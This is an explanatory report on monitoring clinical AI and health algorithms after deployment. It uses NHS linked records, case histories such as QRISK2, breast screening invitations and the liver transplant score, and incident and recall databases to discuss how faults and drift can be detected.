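# Using national health systems to monitor clinical AI after deployment

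## Clinical AI, linked records and the reasons to monitor after approval

Clinical AI is software that uses a trained model or a risk formula to help detect, predict, triage, treat or document illness. As with drugs and implants, regulators check much of it before it goes on sale, but some faults come to light only after years of use on ordinary patients. Post-market surveillance is the collection and analysis of safety and performance data once a product is on sale. National health systems are unusually well equipped for this work because they keep records on nearly everyone in the country and can often link a patient's scan to the same patient's later diagnosis, operation or death. In principle, an analyst could use these records to compare an AI tool's output with what happened to the patient afterwards.

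### The tools in use

Most clinical AI falls into four kinds. Image readers search scans for signs of disease, such as software that examines chest X-rays for possible lung cancer alongside a radiologist. Half of the trusts that run hospitals in England's National Health Service (NHS) had this software by June 2026, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* (2026), and the government has promised £20 million to bring it to the rest by 2029. Risk scores turn facts about a patient into a probability. EuroSCORE II, for instance, uses age, kidney function and other details from before heart surgery to estimate the patient's chance of dying in hospital.

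Triage tools sort patients or scans by urgency. GMJ News' *NHS Accelerates AI Rollout to Reduce Waiting Times and Improve Patient Care* (2026) reports that NHS England is expanding AI triage inside the NHS App, the phone app patients use to reach the service. Note-writing and summarising tools record a consultation and draft the clinical note. British officials call them ambient voice technologies, and in *Information on how AI is used in Health* (2025) they also describe newer products that give patients their own record of the conversation, with advice.

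Some of these tools are easier to check later than others. A missed tumour tends to be diagnosed eventually, but a wrong sentence in a consultation note may never lead to an event that an analyst could look for.

### Why approval tests go out of date

How much checking a tool gets before sale depends on its risk class. In Great Britain, manufacturers of low-risk devices declare their own compliance with the rules, while independent reviewers called Approved Bodies assess the clinical evidence for medium-risk and high-risk devices. Hospitals then use the tool at a later date, on different patients and with different machines from those in the evidence.

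In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, the Royal College of Radiologists (2026), the UK's professional body for radiology, gives an invented example of a tool that moves abnormal head CT scans to the top of the on-call radiologist's list. The tool was not approved for use in children, but the staff did not know this. When a child with bleeding inside the skull was scanned during a busy shift, the software left the scan where it was in the queue, and the report came several hours late. The radiographer had noticed the abnormality but told nobody, assuming the software would raise the alarm. The example illustrates that people change how they work once a tool is there, an effect that no accuracy test on stored images could measure.

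Differences in equipment can also have a large effect. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a commercial AI on 22,673 mammograms (breast X-rays) from a Swiss screening programme. The software scores each mammogram from 0 to 100. Its median score was 10 on Siemens machines, 8 on GE machines and 3 on Philips machines. With the same cut-off for every machine, the software would have missed 12 of the 33 cancers that screening had found on the Philips machines, compared with 2 of 62 on Siemens and 2 of 20 on GE. A lower cut-off for the Philips machines alone reduced the misses to 8, which is still poor. One of the six sites replaced its machine during the study period, and such a change can immediately alter a site's error rate.

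The same thing can happen without new hardware. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) describes a breast screening evaluation in which an update to the mammography machines' software tripled the share of women whom the AI would have called back for more tests, although the AI had not changed. Updates to the AI itself carry a similar risk. The Royal College of Radiologists reports an audit of a tool that measures lung nodules, small spots on a CT scan that can be early cancers. The versions before and after an update disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients their size measurements differed enough to change the follow-up.

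Disease rates also change. Rotalinti and colleagues note that when cancer screening resumed after the Covid-19 shutdowns, detected cancers rose sharply and more of them were advanced, so cut-offs that suited the earlier mix of cases needed resetting. Risk scores can also be unreliable because hospitals define and code illnesses differently. Models that learned one definition of sepsis did badly in hospitals that used another. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, a 2022 paper, cites falling accuracy across many branches of medicine, in simple regression formulas as well as machine learning, and lists changes in clinical practice among the causes.

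### Drift and ground truth

These changes are called drift, which means a change over time in a tool's inputs, its outputs, or how well its outputs match the truth. Inputs drift when, for example, the images become brighter or the patients older. Outputs drift when the software flags 12% of women instead of the 6% it used to flag. The match with the truth gets worse when the software misses more cancers or raises more false alarms than before.

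Measuring that match requires ground truth, the best available answer for judging an AI output. For a suspicious scan, this would ideally be a biopsy result or the patient's eventual outcome, but often it is only the radiologist's report, which is another opinion about the same image.

The length of follow-up makes a great difference to a screening AI's measured accuracy. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography AI on the images of 115,973 women from five NHS screening services. The AI caught 91% of the cancers that screening itself had found. Of all the cancers found within 39 months, a period long enough to include the next three-yearly screen, the AI caught 54% and the first human reader caught 44%. More than half of these 2,001 cancers came to light only after the original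 screening visit, so a hospital that stopped follow-up at the end of that visit would not have known about them. Some were probably not yet visible or not yet present at the visit, so the lower figure is not entirely due to error.

A tool's outputs can drift even when its underlying accuracy holds up. In 2023 Kelly and colleagues ran the same AI at 12 London sites, without affecting anyone's care, using cut-offs they had set on data from 2016. The AI flagged 11.3% of women at one of the two screening services and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. After about two weeks the team reset the cut-offs, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The problem was the original cut-offs, since the AI ranked cancers above healthy breasts about as well throughout as it had on the older images.

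Rotalinti and colleagues, who set out the consensus of an expert group at the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), instead classify drift by which probability has changed. Covariate drift is a change in P(X), the mix of inputs X. Target drift is a change in P(y), the frequency of the true outcome y. Concept drift is a change in P(y|X), the chance of the outcome among patients with the same inputs. Covid-19 vaccination could cause concept drift in a model that predicts Covid deaths, because it made infected patients of a given age, with given symptoms, less likely to die.

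Concept drift is hard to detect from a tool's inputs and outputs. As long as the software and its cut-off stay the same, the outputs depend only on the inputs. If P(y|X) changes while P(X) stays the same, the inputs and the share of patients flagged both look normal, even though the tool is wrong more often. Detecting the change therefore requires data on patients' outcomes. Even with those data, a fall in accuracy is not enough to establish concept drift, because covariate and target drift can produce the same fall.

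### Who must monitor

In the UK the legal duty to monitor falls mainly on the manufacturer, and regulations that took effect in June 2025 set out that duty in more detail. According to Rotalinti and colleagues, regulators mostly check that manufacturers have a proper monitoring process and do not continuously watch the products themselves. But a manufacturer usually cannot see what later happened to the patient. It may have software logs and customer complaints, but the biopsy result is held by a hospital, perhaps not the one that bought the tool, and the death certificate is held somewhere else. Under the MHRA's advice for hospitals, *Understanding post-market surveillance of medical devices*, the hospital and manufacturer agree between themselves what data the manufacturer needs. If it needs clinical outcomes, the hospital has to work through the data rules and find the staff time to provide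 them.

### What a study of harm needs

Outcomes alone cannot show that a product harms people. A study also needs an exposure and a comparison group. Here, the exposure is the use of a particular AI tool on a particular patient. The outcome is an event that matters to the patient, such as a late diagnosis or a death. The comparison group consists of similar patients on whom the tool was not used, and researchers use it to estimate what would have happened without the tool.

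*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study published in 2025, covers 463,094 women at 12 sites, of whom 260,739 had their mammograms read with AI support. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, and called back about the same proportion for further tests. The comparison is weak because radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the two groups of women may have differed in ways that affect how many cancers there were to find. Detected cancers can also be counted quickly, whereas a cancer missed because of the AI can take years to be found, and by then the woman may be treated at a different hospital.

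### One patient's path through the records

Linked records solve that last problem. An analyst creates them by using a common identifier to join one person's records from different sources, such as hospitals, pharmacies and death certificates. In England and Wales the identifier is the ten-digit NHS number. Scotland has its own equivalent, and the Nordic countries use the personal identity number that residents also need for tax and banking.

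Helen Marsh, an invented patient aged 58, attends breast screening in England during a trial in which AI replaces one of the two radiologists who would normally read her mammogram.

| Date | Event | Who holds the record | Its use in a study |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Mammogram; the AI and one radiologist find nothing | Screening service | Exposure |
| October 2025 | Helen finds a lump and sees her GP | General practice | First symptom |
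| November 2025 | A biopsy shows cancer | Hospital laboratory | Ground truth |
| January 2026 | Entry with the date, type and stage of the cancer | National cancer registry | Outcome |

Nobody at any one of these organisations can see the whole sequence, but Helen's NHS number is on every entry. An analyst takes the list of women who had a clear, AI-read mammogram in 2024 and matches their NHS numbers against the cancer registry. A registry is a standing database of everyone with a given disease, procedure or implant. The match shows that Helen was diagnosed 20 months after her screen, well before her next one was due in 2027. Doctors call a cancer diagnosed between a clear screen and the next one an interval cancer.

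Her case proves nothing by itself. The tumour may have started to grow after the mammogram, and two radiologists might have missed it as well. The evidence comes from comparing the rate of interval cancers among women whose mammograms the AI read with the rate among women who had two human readers. This comparison requires the record in the first row of the table, which shows that AI read the scan.

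Without a shared identifier, the analyst would have to match records by name, date of birth and address, and would lose some of the women who had moved or changed their surname. Blum and colleagues linked their Swiss mammograms to the regional cancer registry through an identifier from the screening programme. They found 15 cancers diagnosed within a year of a mammogram that radiologists had judged clear. The AI, at its general cut-off, would have flagged 10 of them.

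### What "single-payer" means

In a single-payer system, one public funder pays for most of the whole population's care, whether or not it owns the hospitals. The NHS owns most of its hospitals and employs their staff, whereas public insurance in Canada pays doctors who are largely in private practice. Taiwan and South Korea each run one national insurance scheme, although South Korean patients still pay a considerable part of their costs themselves. England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland each have their own NHS, and regional or local government handles much of the tax money in the Nordic countries, so under a strict definition these systems have several payers. A looser definition that includes all of these tax-funded systems is useful for monitoring.

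The payer matters for monitoring mainly because payments create records. A funder that pays for nearly everything has a record of nearly every treatment, wherever in the country the patient goes. But a payment record may show that a hospital carried out a scan without showing the stage of the tumour or whether AI read the image, and care that patients buy privately may not appear in the funder's records.

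How a country pays for health care does not determine whether it covers the whole population, gives patients a common identifier or legally allows their records to be linked, and it can have one of these without the others. Canada pays publicly, but through provinces and territories that issue their own health numbers, so a patient who moves from Ontario to Alberta gets a new one. Switzerland relies on compulsory private insurance, yet Blum and colleagues could link mammograms to later cancers, at least within one canton. They needed an ethics committee's approval, and women in the programme must consent separately before anyone may use their anonymised data for statistics.

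## Case histories of faulty algorithms in the NHS

The NHS was applying automated formulas and rules to large parts of the population well before hospitals began to buy image-reading AI. Three of them later caused public trouble: a heart-risk calculator in GP software, the rules for inviting women to breast screening, and a score for sharing out donor livers. None was machine learning in the modern sense. The calculator and the liver score are formulas with fixed weights, and the screening software sorted women by year of birth. They are still relevant to clinical AI because the trouble came from things any such tool depends on, such as the codes it reads from a patient's record or the outcome its designers chose to predict. One of these faults lasted about seven years, even though a formula is easier to check than a neural network, since anyone who has the weights can redo the sum.

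### The heart-risk calculator

QRISK2 estimates a patient's chance of having a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. GPs use it to decide whom to offer statins, which lower cholesterol. Since 2014 the national guideline has set the threshold at 10%, down from 20%. ClinRisk developed the calculator, and TPP built it into SystmOne, the record system in about 2,600 GP practices.

The fault was in how data passed from patient records to the formula. GP systems store diagnoses as short codes, and SystmOne used a different set of codes from QRISK2. In Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), TPP blamed codes that were missing before it integrated the tool and errors in translating one set into the other. For example, if the code for an irregular heartbeat had no match, the calculator would leave out that condition and the score would be too low.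 Other errors made scores too high.

The online version of QRISK2 worked properly throughout. The SystmOne version also worked properly when a GP cleared the form and typed in the patient's details by hand, as David Geddes of NHS England explained in a letter to practices, printed in the GP magazine Pulse as *In full*. Only the scores that SystmOne produced from the patient's record were unreliable, and some of those went back to 2009. TPP estimated that 260,000 to 270,000 patients were affected, or about 100 per practice.

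NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017) credits TPP with finding the error in April 2016 but does not explain how. The MHRA heard about it on 26 April and wrote to practices on 11 May, according to Management in Practice's *Computer bug affects patients’ medication doses* (2016). Some GPs may have had earlier hints, since GP leaders recalled in Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* that pop-up messages had warned of possible inaccuracy for some months. TPP disabled the calculator only after the MHRA told it to. The Department of Health also paused new contracts with the company, according to Digital Health's *TPP contracts under review while QRisk2 issue is resolved* (2016).

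By 9 June TPP had corrected the code translation and recalculated patients' scores. Practices received lists of people to review, starting with those not on statins whose score had risen from below 20% to 20% or more. Patients on statins whose score had fallen below 10% came further down the list. For patients who had since moved to practices with other software, the NHS's central data body traced the new practice and sent it the patient's NHS number with the old and new scores. TPP later paid practices £6.50 per affected patient, and the practices had until October 2017 to finish the work.

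The MHRA (2016) judged the overall risk to patients to be low, and TPP said that most of the errors were too small to change anyone's treatment. That may well be right, but neither the MHRA's statement nor NHS England's instructions to practices includes a count of heart attacks or strokes among the people with wrong scores. The recalculation could not show exactly how wrong the old scores had been, because it used current data and part of any rise was due to age. In advice attached to Geddes's letter, two of NHS England's national clinical directors suggested that, for patients already taking statins, GPs admit that nobody knew what the correct score would have been without the drug.

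### The breast screening invitations

On 2 May 2018 Jeremy Hunt, then health secretary, told Parliament that a "computer algorithm failure" dating back to 2009 had left an estimated 450,000 women in England without an invitation to their final breast screen. He said in the debate, *Breast Cancer Screening* (2018), that between 135 and 270 of them might have had their lives shortened. A month later, in a written statement, Hunt (2018) reduced the figures to at most 174,000 women and fewer than 75 shortened lives. In December the Independent Breast Screening Review (2018), which he had commissioned, concluded that there had been no large-scale algorithm failure.

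The confusion was about when screening should stop. Most units select women by year of birth and invite everyone of the right age at a given GP practice every three years. A woman's last invitation therefore comes in the year she turns 68, 69 or 70, depending on when her practice is due. The programme had worked this way since the late 1980s. In November 2013 officials rewrote the service specification and added that women should be screened every 36 months "until they reach the age of 71". The Review believed this wording was a mistake. Nobody told the screening units about a new policy or changed the software. When Public Health England, the agency that supported the programme, later checked invitations against the new wording, many women who had followed the normal schedule appeared to have missed a screen.

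The agency wrote to about 196,000 women and later found that it had included 74,000 of them by mistake. Of the other 122,000, about 117,000 had received their last invitation in the year they turned 68, as designed. Only about 5,000 women over nine years should have had another invitation before they turned 70. The Review blamed these cases mainly on staff errors in using two clumsy computer systems and on units that had fallen behind schedule.

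There was also a real software fault, though it affected few women. In 2009 the AgeX trial began testing extra screening for women just below and just above the usual ages. For each batch of invitations, the software chose at random whether to add the younger group or the older one. It used a date that staff entered for the batch to work out who was in the older group. If a batch ran from December 2015 into January 2016 and staff entered the January date, the software subtracted 70 from 2016 and treated anyone born before 1946 as past the normal age. A woman born on 15 December 1945 was still 69 when the batch started and was due a routine screen, but she had a 50% chance of missing it.

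The company maintaining the software had questioned this use of the date in 2009, and the government's product owner told it to carry on. In March 2017 a screening unit in the West Midlands noticed that the software was leaving some women out before their 71st birthday. The supplier replied, correctly, that the software was following the year-of-birth rule in its design.

Some women had also noticed before the publicity that they had not been invited. YouGov surveyed the women on the final list for the Review, and 345 of the 2,496 who replied said they had noticed. Only 86 of the 345 had raised it with anyone, and fewer than a quarter of those 86 got an appointment as a result. The respondents chose to take part, so these proportions may not hold for the women who did not reply.

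Public Health England made the discovery while checking a different problem. Nine units had been inviting too many women under 50, and in December 2017 the agency asked for their data to make sure they had stopped. A system introduced in 2016 let it see invitations across the whole country for the first time. These had previously been held in 82 separate databases. Some older women seemed to have stopped being invited at the wrong age, so the agency widened its search. The AgeX researchers told it that the software was working as designed, and its own quality assurance lead explained that the programme had always gone by year of birth. The agency nevertheless relied on legal advice that the 2013 wording applied, and used that wording for women whose last screen was due as early as 2009.

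Public Health England apologised, and units offered catch-up appointments. In September 2018 the agency changed the trial software to use exact dates of birth. The government accepted all of the Review's recommendations, according to the UK government's *Independent Breast Screening Review* (2019). The estimate of fewer than 75 shortened lives came from a statistical model, not a count of deaths. Doctors disagree about the benefit of screening in the age group concerned, and the estimate covered far more women than the 5,000 who, by the Review's estimate, had actually missed an invitation.

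### The liver transplant score

In the liver case the software did what its designers intended, and the dispute was over whether they had designed it well. About 700 people in the UK were waiting for a liver in 2023. Since 2018 a national scheme has used the Transplant Benefit Score to decide which of them should be offered many of the livers from deceased donors. The formula predicts how long a patient would live over the next five years with the liver on offer, and how long without a transplant. The score is the difference:

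benefit = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

Both terms count only the first five years. In a hypothetical example, a woman of 30 is expected to live 3.5 of those years without a transplant and 4.8 with one, a gain of 1.3 years. A man of 62 is expected to live 1.5 years without a transplant and 4.3 with one, a gain of 2.8. The liver goes to him, even though she might live another 40 years with it, because survival beyond five years doesn't count.

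*Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a letter to The Lancet by Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023), criticised the score's treatment of younger patients and patients with cancer, and argued for transparent algorithms that patients and clinicians can understand. A surgeon's online version of the score let people see the problem for themselves. *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* describes a patient who learned from this tool how heavily her age counted against her. It also quotes Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, who told the Financial Times that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority, however ill they were.

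The published reply came from transplant clinicians in Leeds and London, not from NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme. Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023) argued in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* that younger patients with cancer often have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. They also pointed out that because there are too few livers, any change that helps one patient harms another.

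*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, an evaluation of the scheme's first two years, found that deaths on the waiting list fell and patients lived longer after joining it, while survival after transplant did not get worse. The evaluation compared outcomes before and after the scheme began, so other improvements in care may explain part of the gain. These overall results also do not settle the critics' objection, because total deaths can fall while one group gets fewer livers. After 2018, donor livers shifted from younger patients to older ones, and death rates became similar across ages. Whether that is fairer depends partly on how much weight to give to the years a young patient stands to lose. Survival data cannot determine that weight, so there is no agreed number of people harmed.

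### What a search of the records could have done

| Case | Search before the problem was known | Could a search have found it sooner? | Use of records in tracing people |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRISK2 | None that the official accounts mention | Yes, by comparing scores in SystmOne with the online calculator | Found patients even after they had changed practice |
| Breast screening | Yes, of invitation data, to check on a different fault | Yes, especially after the national system arrived in 2016 | Reached almost all the women within weeks, many of them needlessly |
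| Liver score | Monitoring covered deaths and survival | Yes, by breaking down offers by age and diagnosis | No agreed list of people to trace |

The quickest checks would have been to run a few hundred SystmOne patients through the online calculator in 2009, and to test the liver formula on invented patients of different ages before launch. Neither needed linked outcomes. Finding the QRISK2 error from outcomes would have been harder. Suppose all 260,000 affected patients had a true ten-year risk of 11% but a score of 9%. A practice with 100 of them would see about 1.1 heart attacks or strokes a year instead of the expected 0.9, which nobody would notice. Across the country there would be about 2,860 a year instead of 2,340, a clear difference. But an analyst in 2012 would not have known which patients to pool, and including everyone else with a SystmOne score would have diluted the excess.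 Real errors also went in both directions, and statins would have prevented some of the predicted events, a feedback effect that makes good and bad scores harder to tell apart.

Records were most useful once somebody knew what to look for. The old QRISK2 scores were still in patients' notes, so TPP could compare them with new ones. In the screening case, Public Health England wrote to 195,565 women in England within 16 days of Hunt's announcement and, by 1 June, to another 669 who had moved to other parts of the UK. But by the Review's count, about 129,000 of these women were wrongly told that they might have missed a screen. The agency could find people quickly from its invitation data, but it had misunderstood who was due an invitation. An analyst looking for AI errors could make the same mistake if the hospital had changed a tool's cut-off or intended use without recording it.

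### Faults that nobody found

These cases are known because somebody eventually noticed a fault. None of the official accounts credits the discovery to the Yellow Card scheme, the MHRA's channel for reports of suspected harm. The cases cannot show how many other faults went unnoticed, or how long a typical fault lasts. They probably also over-represent errors that leave a trace, such as a stored score or a missing invitation.

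Hunt's announcement concerned only the English programme, and Scotland uses different screening software. But the Scottish service then audited its own records and found 1,762 women who had not received their final invitation, because small delays had built up over the years. In March 2025, NHS England (2025) announced that it was contacting 5,261 people who had missed screening invitations because their GP registration had never been completed. A check that covers only fully registered patients would miss all of them.

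## Reports of suspected harm from AI devices

Drug regulators have long depended on spontaneous reports, in which a clinician, patient or manufacturer tells them about a suspected harm. The UK set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after thalidomide, taken for morning sickness, caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies. Medical device regulators also collect spontaneous reports, so their databases are an obvious place to look for harm from clinical AI.

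### How a report about a drug becomes a warning

Regulators need reports because drug trials are usually too small to reveal rare reactions. Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, note that these trials generally have no more than 3,000 participants. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has a 74% chance of producing no cases. Once the drug is on sale, millions may take it, and a doctor will eventually see a case.

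Suppose a GP sees a patient with jaundice three weeks after he started a new antibiotic. She reports the drug, the dose, the batch number, his other medicines and how he fared after stopping the antibiotic. The regulator's staff convert her description to standard terms from a shared medical dictionary so they can count it with similar reports from other doctors. They then look for a signal, a pattern in the data that suggests harm and calls for investigation but does not prove a cause.

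Assessors judge the cause by asking whether the jaundice cleared when the patient stopped the drug and whether it came back if he took the drug again. They also check whether another medicine could explain it. They grade each case on a scale from "certain" to "unlikely", with separate categories for reports that contain too little information. If the evidence supports a link to the drug, the regulator can add a warning to the leaflet, restrict who may take the drug or withdraw it.

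### Where UK reports go

Yellow Card also accepts reports on medical devices, including software, from health workers and the public. In Scotland and Northern Ireland, health staff send device reports to separate national centres. Manufacturers, who have a legal duty to report, use a different MHRA website. According to the MHRA's *Post-market surveillance of medical devices* (2023), they must report an event if they suspect that the device contributed to it and it led, or might have led, to death or a serious decline in someone's health. An event that injured nobody still counts if a repeat could cause injury.

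NHS staff in England use the Learn from Patient Safety Events service to record anything that harmed a patient or could have done, usually by filling in a form in their hospital's incident software. Unlike a Yellow Card report, which starts from a suspected product, these records start from something that went wrong in a patient's care. If a scan report comes several hours late, a nurse may record the delay without knowing that software had set the order in which scans were read.

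Software seldom injures anyone directly, and the MHRA expects most of the harm it causes to come from decisions based on wrong outputs. For example, someone may not see a doctor because a skin app gave a false result, or a doctor may prescribe the wrong dose because a calculator was faulty. In older written evidence to a parliamentary committee, the AI and Digital Healthcare Group of University Hospitals Birmingham/University of Birmingham wrote that Yellow Card "was not envisioned" for AI devices. The group added that there was little understanding of what counts as an adverse event involving AI, or of when to report one.

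### Algorithmovigilance

Monitoring the safety of drugs is called pharmacovigilance. In 2021 Peter Embi proposed the name "algorithmovigilance" for similar work on algorithms in health care. Balendran and colleagues adopted the term and identified five practices to borrow from pharmacovigilance.

| Practice | Use with drugs | Proposal for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Studies after approval | Larger and more varied groups of patients, longer follow-up, periodic safety reports | Tests on newer data, in other hospitals and in other clinical settings, and studies of the effect on staff and patients |
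| Case reports | Drug, dose, batch, other medicines | Software version, scanner, data processing, work setting, steps that led to the error |
| Standard terms | Shared dictionary of reactions | Shared terms for the data, the model and the way developers tested it |
| Judging the cause | Stop the drug, or give it again | Reproduce the error, then test each part of the system to find the one responsible |
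| Telling users | Leaflets that list reactions by seriousness and frequency | Similar documents for staff and patients, and a public database of known problems in health care |

The cause of a suspected harm is in one way easier to judge with AI than with a drug. Giving a patient a suspect drug again can be dangerous, but a hospital can repeatedly run an old scan through the same AI if it has kept the scan and knows which version analysed it. If the AI is suspected of missing a tumour, a rerun can confirm the miss but can't show whether the radiologist would have found the tumour without the AI.

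The proposal for leaflets is harder to carry out. In a drug leaflet, a "common" reaction is one that affects between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 patients. To classify an AI error this way, the manufacturer would have to know how many patients the tool had been used on and how often it was wrong, and case reports don't contain either figure.

### The proportional reporting ratio

A regulator with thousands of reports needs a quick way to decide which products to investigate. One widely used statistic is the proportional reporting ratio. It takes the share of a product's reports that concern a given problem, such as a missed diagnosis, and divides it by the same share for all other products.

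| | Missed diagnosis | Other problems | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| All other tools | 40 | 760 | 800 |

ratio = (12 ÷ 60) / (40 ÷ 800) = 0.20 / 0.05 = 4

Missed diagnoses make up 20% of the reports on Tool A and 5% of the reports on other tools. By a common rule of thumb, this difference counts as a signal if the first percentage is at least twice the second, Tool A has at least three reports of missed diagnoses, and a chi-squared test, which checks whether chance could easily explain the gap, gives a value of at least 4. Here the chi-squared value is about 20, so Tool A deserves a closer look.

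The calculation divides by the number of reports rather than the number of scans each tool has read, which the regulator does not know, so it does not show that Tool A misses four times as many diagnoses. Suppose Tool A has read three million scans and all the other tools together have read one million. Tool A then has 4 reports of a missed diagnosis per million scans, and the others have 40. Even these figures would not be rates of harm, because nobody knows what share of missed diagnoses gets reported.

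The ratio can also change while the number of missed diagnoses stays the same. For example, 30 of Tool A's other reports might be complaints about a login fault. If the manufacturer had fixed the fault before anyone complained, Tool A would have only 30 reports. The 12 missed diagnoses would then make up 40% of them, and the ratio would be 8. The ratio also depends on which tools are used for comparison. If most of them write consultation notes, almost any tool that reads scans will have a high ratio for missed diagnoses.

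### American reports on AI devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes device reports in its Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to AI devices. Two products accounted for 63% of them. A laboratory machine that identifies microbes had 319 reports, mostly of misidentified microbes, and a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app had 275.

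In one analysis, more than 98% of reports about AI devices came from fewer than five devices, compared with about 85% of reports about devices without AI. The 98% figure seems too high, since the four largest product categories in the same analysis contain only 776 of the 943 reports, or 82%. The reports are still concentrated enough to make comparisons difficult. A proportional reporting ratio for a cancer detector, for example, would mostly compare it with a glucose meter and a machine for identifying bacteria.

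Babic and colleagues do not call the two products unsafe, because their manufacturers may simply be more diligent about reporting. A small number of reports does not show that a product is safe, either. A remote heart-rate monitoring system had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that never reached the intended staff.

None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, which matters particularly for AI because its accuracy can vary between hospitals. The date was missing from 32% of the reports, compared with 22% for medical devices in general. The reporter's occupation was missing from 30%, compared with 13% for medical devices in general.

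The report categories can also mislead. Manufacturers and others filed 91% of the reports as malfunctions and two as deaths. Both people who died had used the glucose meter, but one family said the death was unrelated to it, and there was no indication that the other death was related. Another report, filed as an injury, involved software that estimates blood flow in the heart and had given a patient a falsely reassuring result. The manufacturer later blamed a mistake by one of its human analysts.

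The faults reported in AI devices often have nothing to do with AI. Of 266 MAUDE reports on machine-learning devices from 2015 to 2021, 184 concerned a single model of mammography machine, mostly because of mechanical problems such as parts that broke or moved unexpectedly. User errors were much rarer in these reports but more likely to have harmed someone.

Reports on software that is a medical device in its own right are even scarcer. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* counts 215 from 2015 to 2019, when MAUDE received 5.1 million reports on all devices. *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, a more recent search by the regulatory consultancy Hardian Health, found no reports or recalls in ten product categories covering 244 stand-alone AI devices. These devices include 83 triage tools for scans and 32 tools that look for possible cancers. The finding of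 no reports may be slightly off, since Babic and colleagues list two in the same triage category.

Hardian Health considers three explanations for the small number of reports: nobody uses the tools, the tools never cause harm, or nobody reports the harm. It favours the last, which is surely right for at least some of the tools. Radiologists use such software, and even accurate software makes mistakes. If tools in everyday use miss cancers at anything like the 9% rate of Google's AI in the British screening study, two reports or none cannot be a full record.

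### Recalls

In the United States, a recall is a manufacturer's correction or removal of a product that breaks FDA rules, so a software recall may just be an update. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 AI devices. Manufacturers attributed 109 of these to errors in diagnosis or measurement and 44 to delays or loss of function. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of the device's clearance for sale, roughly twice the share for all devices cleared by the same route.

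That route, known as 510(k), does not require manufacturers to test a device on new patients. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, which suggests that better testing before sale would have caught some of the faults. But many of the devices were new when the study ended, which left little time for late recalls. Tools whose accuracy declines over five years would hardly show up in these figures.

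Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a slightly earlier cut-off date in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* and counted 43 recalled devices out of 903. Half of these recalls came within about 15 months of approval. The team also searched MAUDE and the safety notices that manufacturers had issued in 18 European countries, including the UK. They found nothing in either source for 826 of the 903 devices, including 22 of the 43 recalled ones.

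About half of the recalled devices had no matching report or notice. Some manufacturers may have found the fault through their own tests. The researchers also matched records by product and company name, so they could have missed reports that used a different name. The entries they did find seemed to be linked to recalls, as 8 of the 16 devices that appeared in both sources had been recalled. The most commonly recorded problems for recalled products involved how people used the device, and these affected 12 of the 43.

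### Counting reports in the UK

An analyst counting Yellow Card reports on AI would first have to identify which reports concern AI devices. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the databases of 20 regulators as of May 2025. Most did not mark which devices used AI, mainly because the standard systems for naming devices have no term for it. The FDA keeps a separate list of AI devices, but Ong, Kale and colleagues doubted whether some of the products belonged on it.

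In the UK, the public can search the MHRA's device register only by device type and manufacturer, and the register does not show product names. A separate government website lists safety alerts and notices, but its search is also limited. The same product may have different names in different countries. When Ong and colleagues looked for AI incidents in American, European and Australian records, they had to compile their own list of products, adapt the search to each database and screen the results by hand. They tried using software to read the reports, but it was not accurate enough.

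### Why AI errors go unreported

A missed cancer looks like ordinary disease, so it is less likely to make a doctor suspicious than a drug reaction, which is often sudden and strange. When Helen Marsh, the fictional screening patient, found a lump 19 months after her clear mammogram, her GP would have had no particular reason to think of the software.

The GP may not know that the screening service used AI. A radiologist who looks at the old mammogram again, perhaps at a different hospital, is probably best placed to suspect the tool. To report it, that radiologist would need to know which software had read the mammogram, know that Yellow Card accepts reports on software, and find time to write one.

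It can also be unclear what counts as a failure. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that predicts an 80% chance of disease in a patient who turns out to be healthy. This isn't evidence of a malfunction, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If the device gives the same prediction for 100 patients and only 30 of them have the disease, something is clearly wrong, but no single patient's case would reveal it.

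The same difficulty arises with tools that give a yes or no answer. Suppose a hospital sees 100 cancers a year and its AI misses 10, in line with the manufacturer's stated accuracy. After an update it misses 13. Nobody can tell which three are the extra ones, because each of the 13 looks like the kind of miss the manufacturer had already disclosed. Hardian Health argues that manufacturers should have to report any missed cancer because the consequences can be so serious. This would produce far more reports, but most would describe expected errors, and the regulator would still need to know the total number of cancers to notice that the miss rate had risen.

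Some failures don't lead to an event. Babic and colleagues point out that doctors may ignore a useless triage tool. They have little reason to report it as a malfunction, and the hospital may go on paying for it.

### What reports can catch

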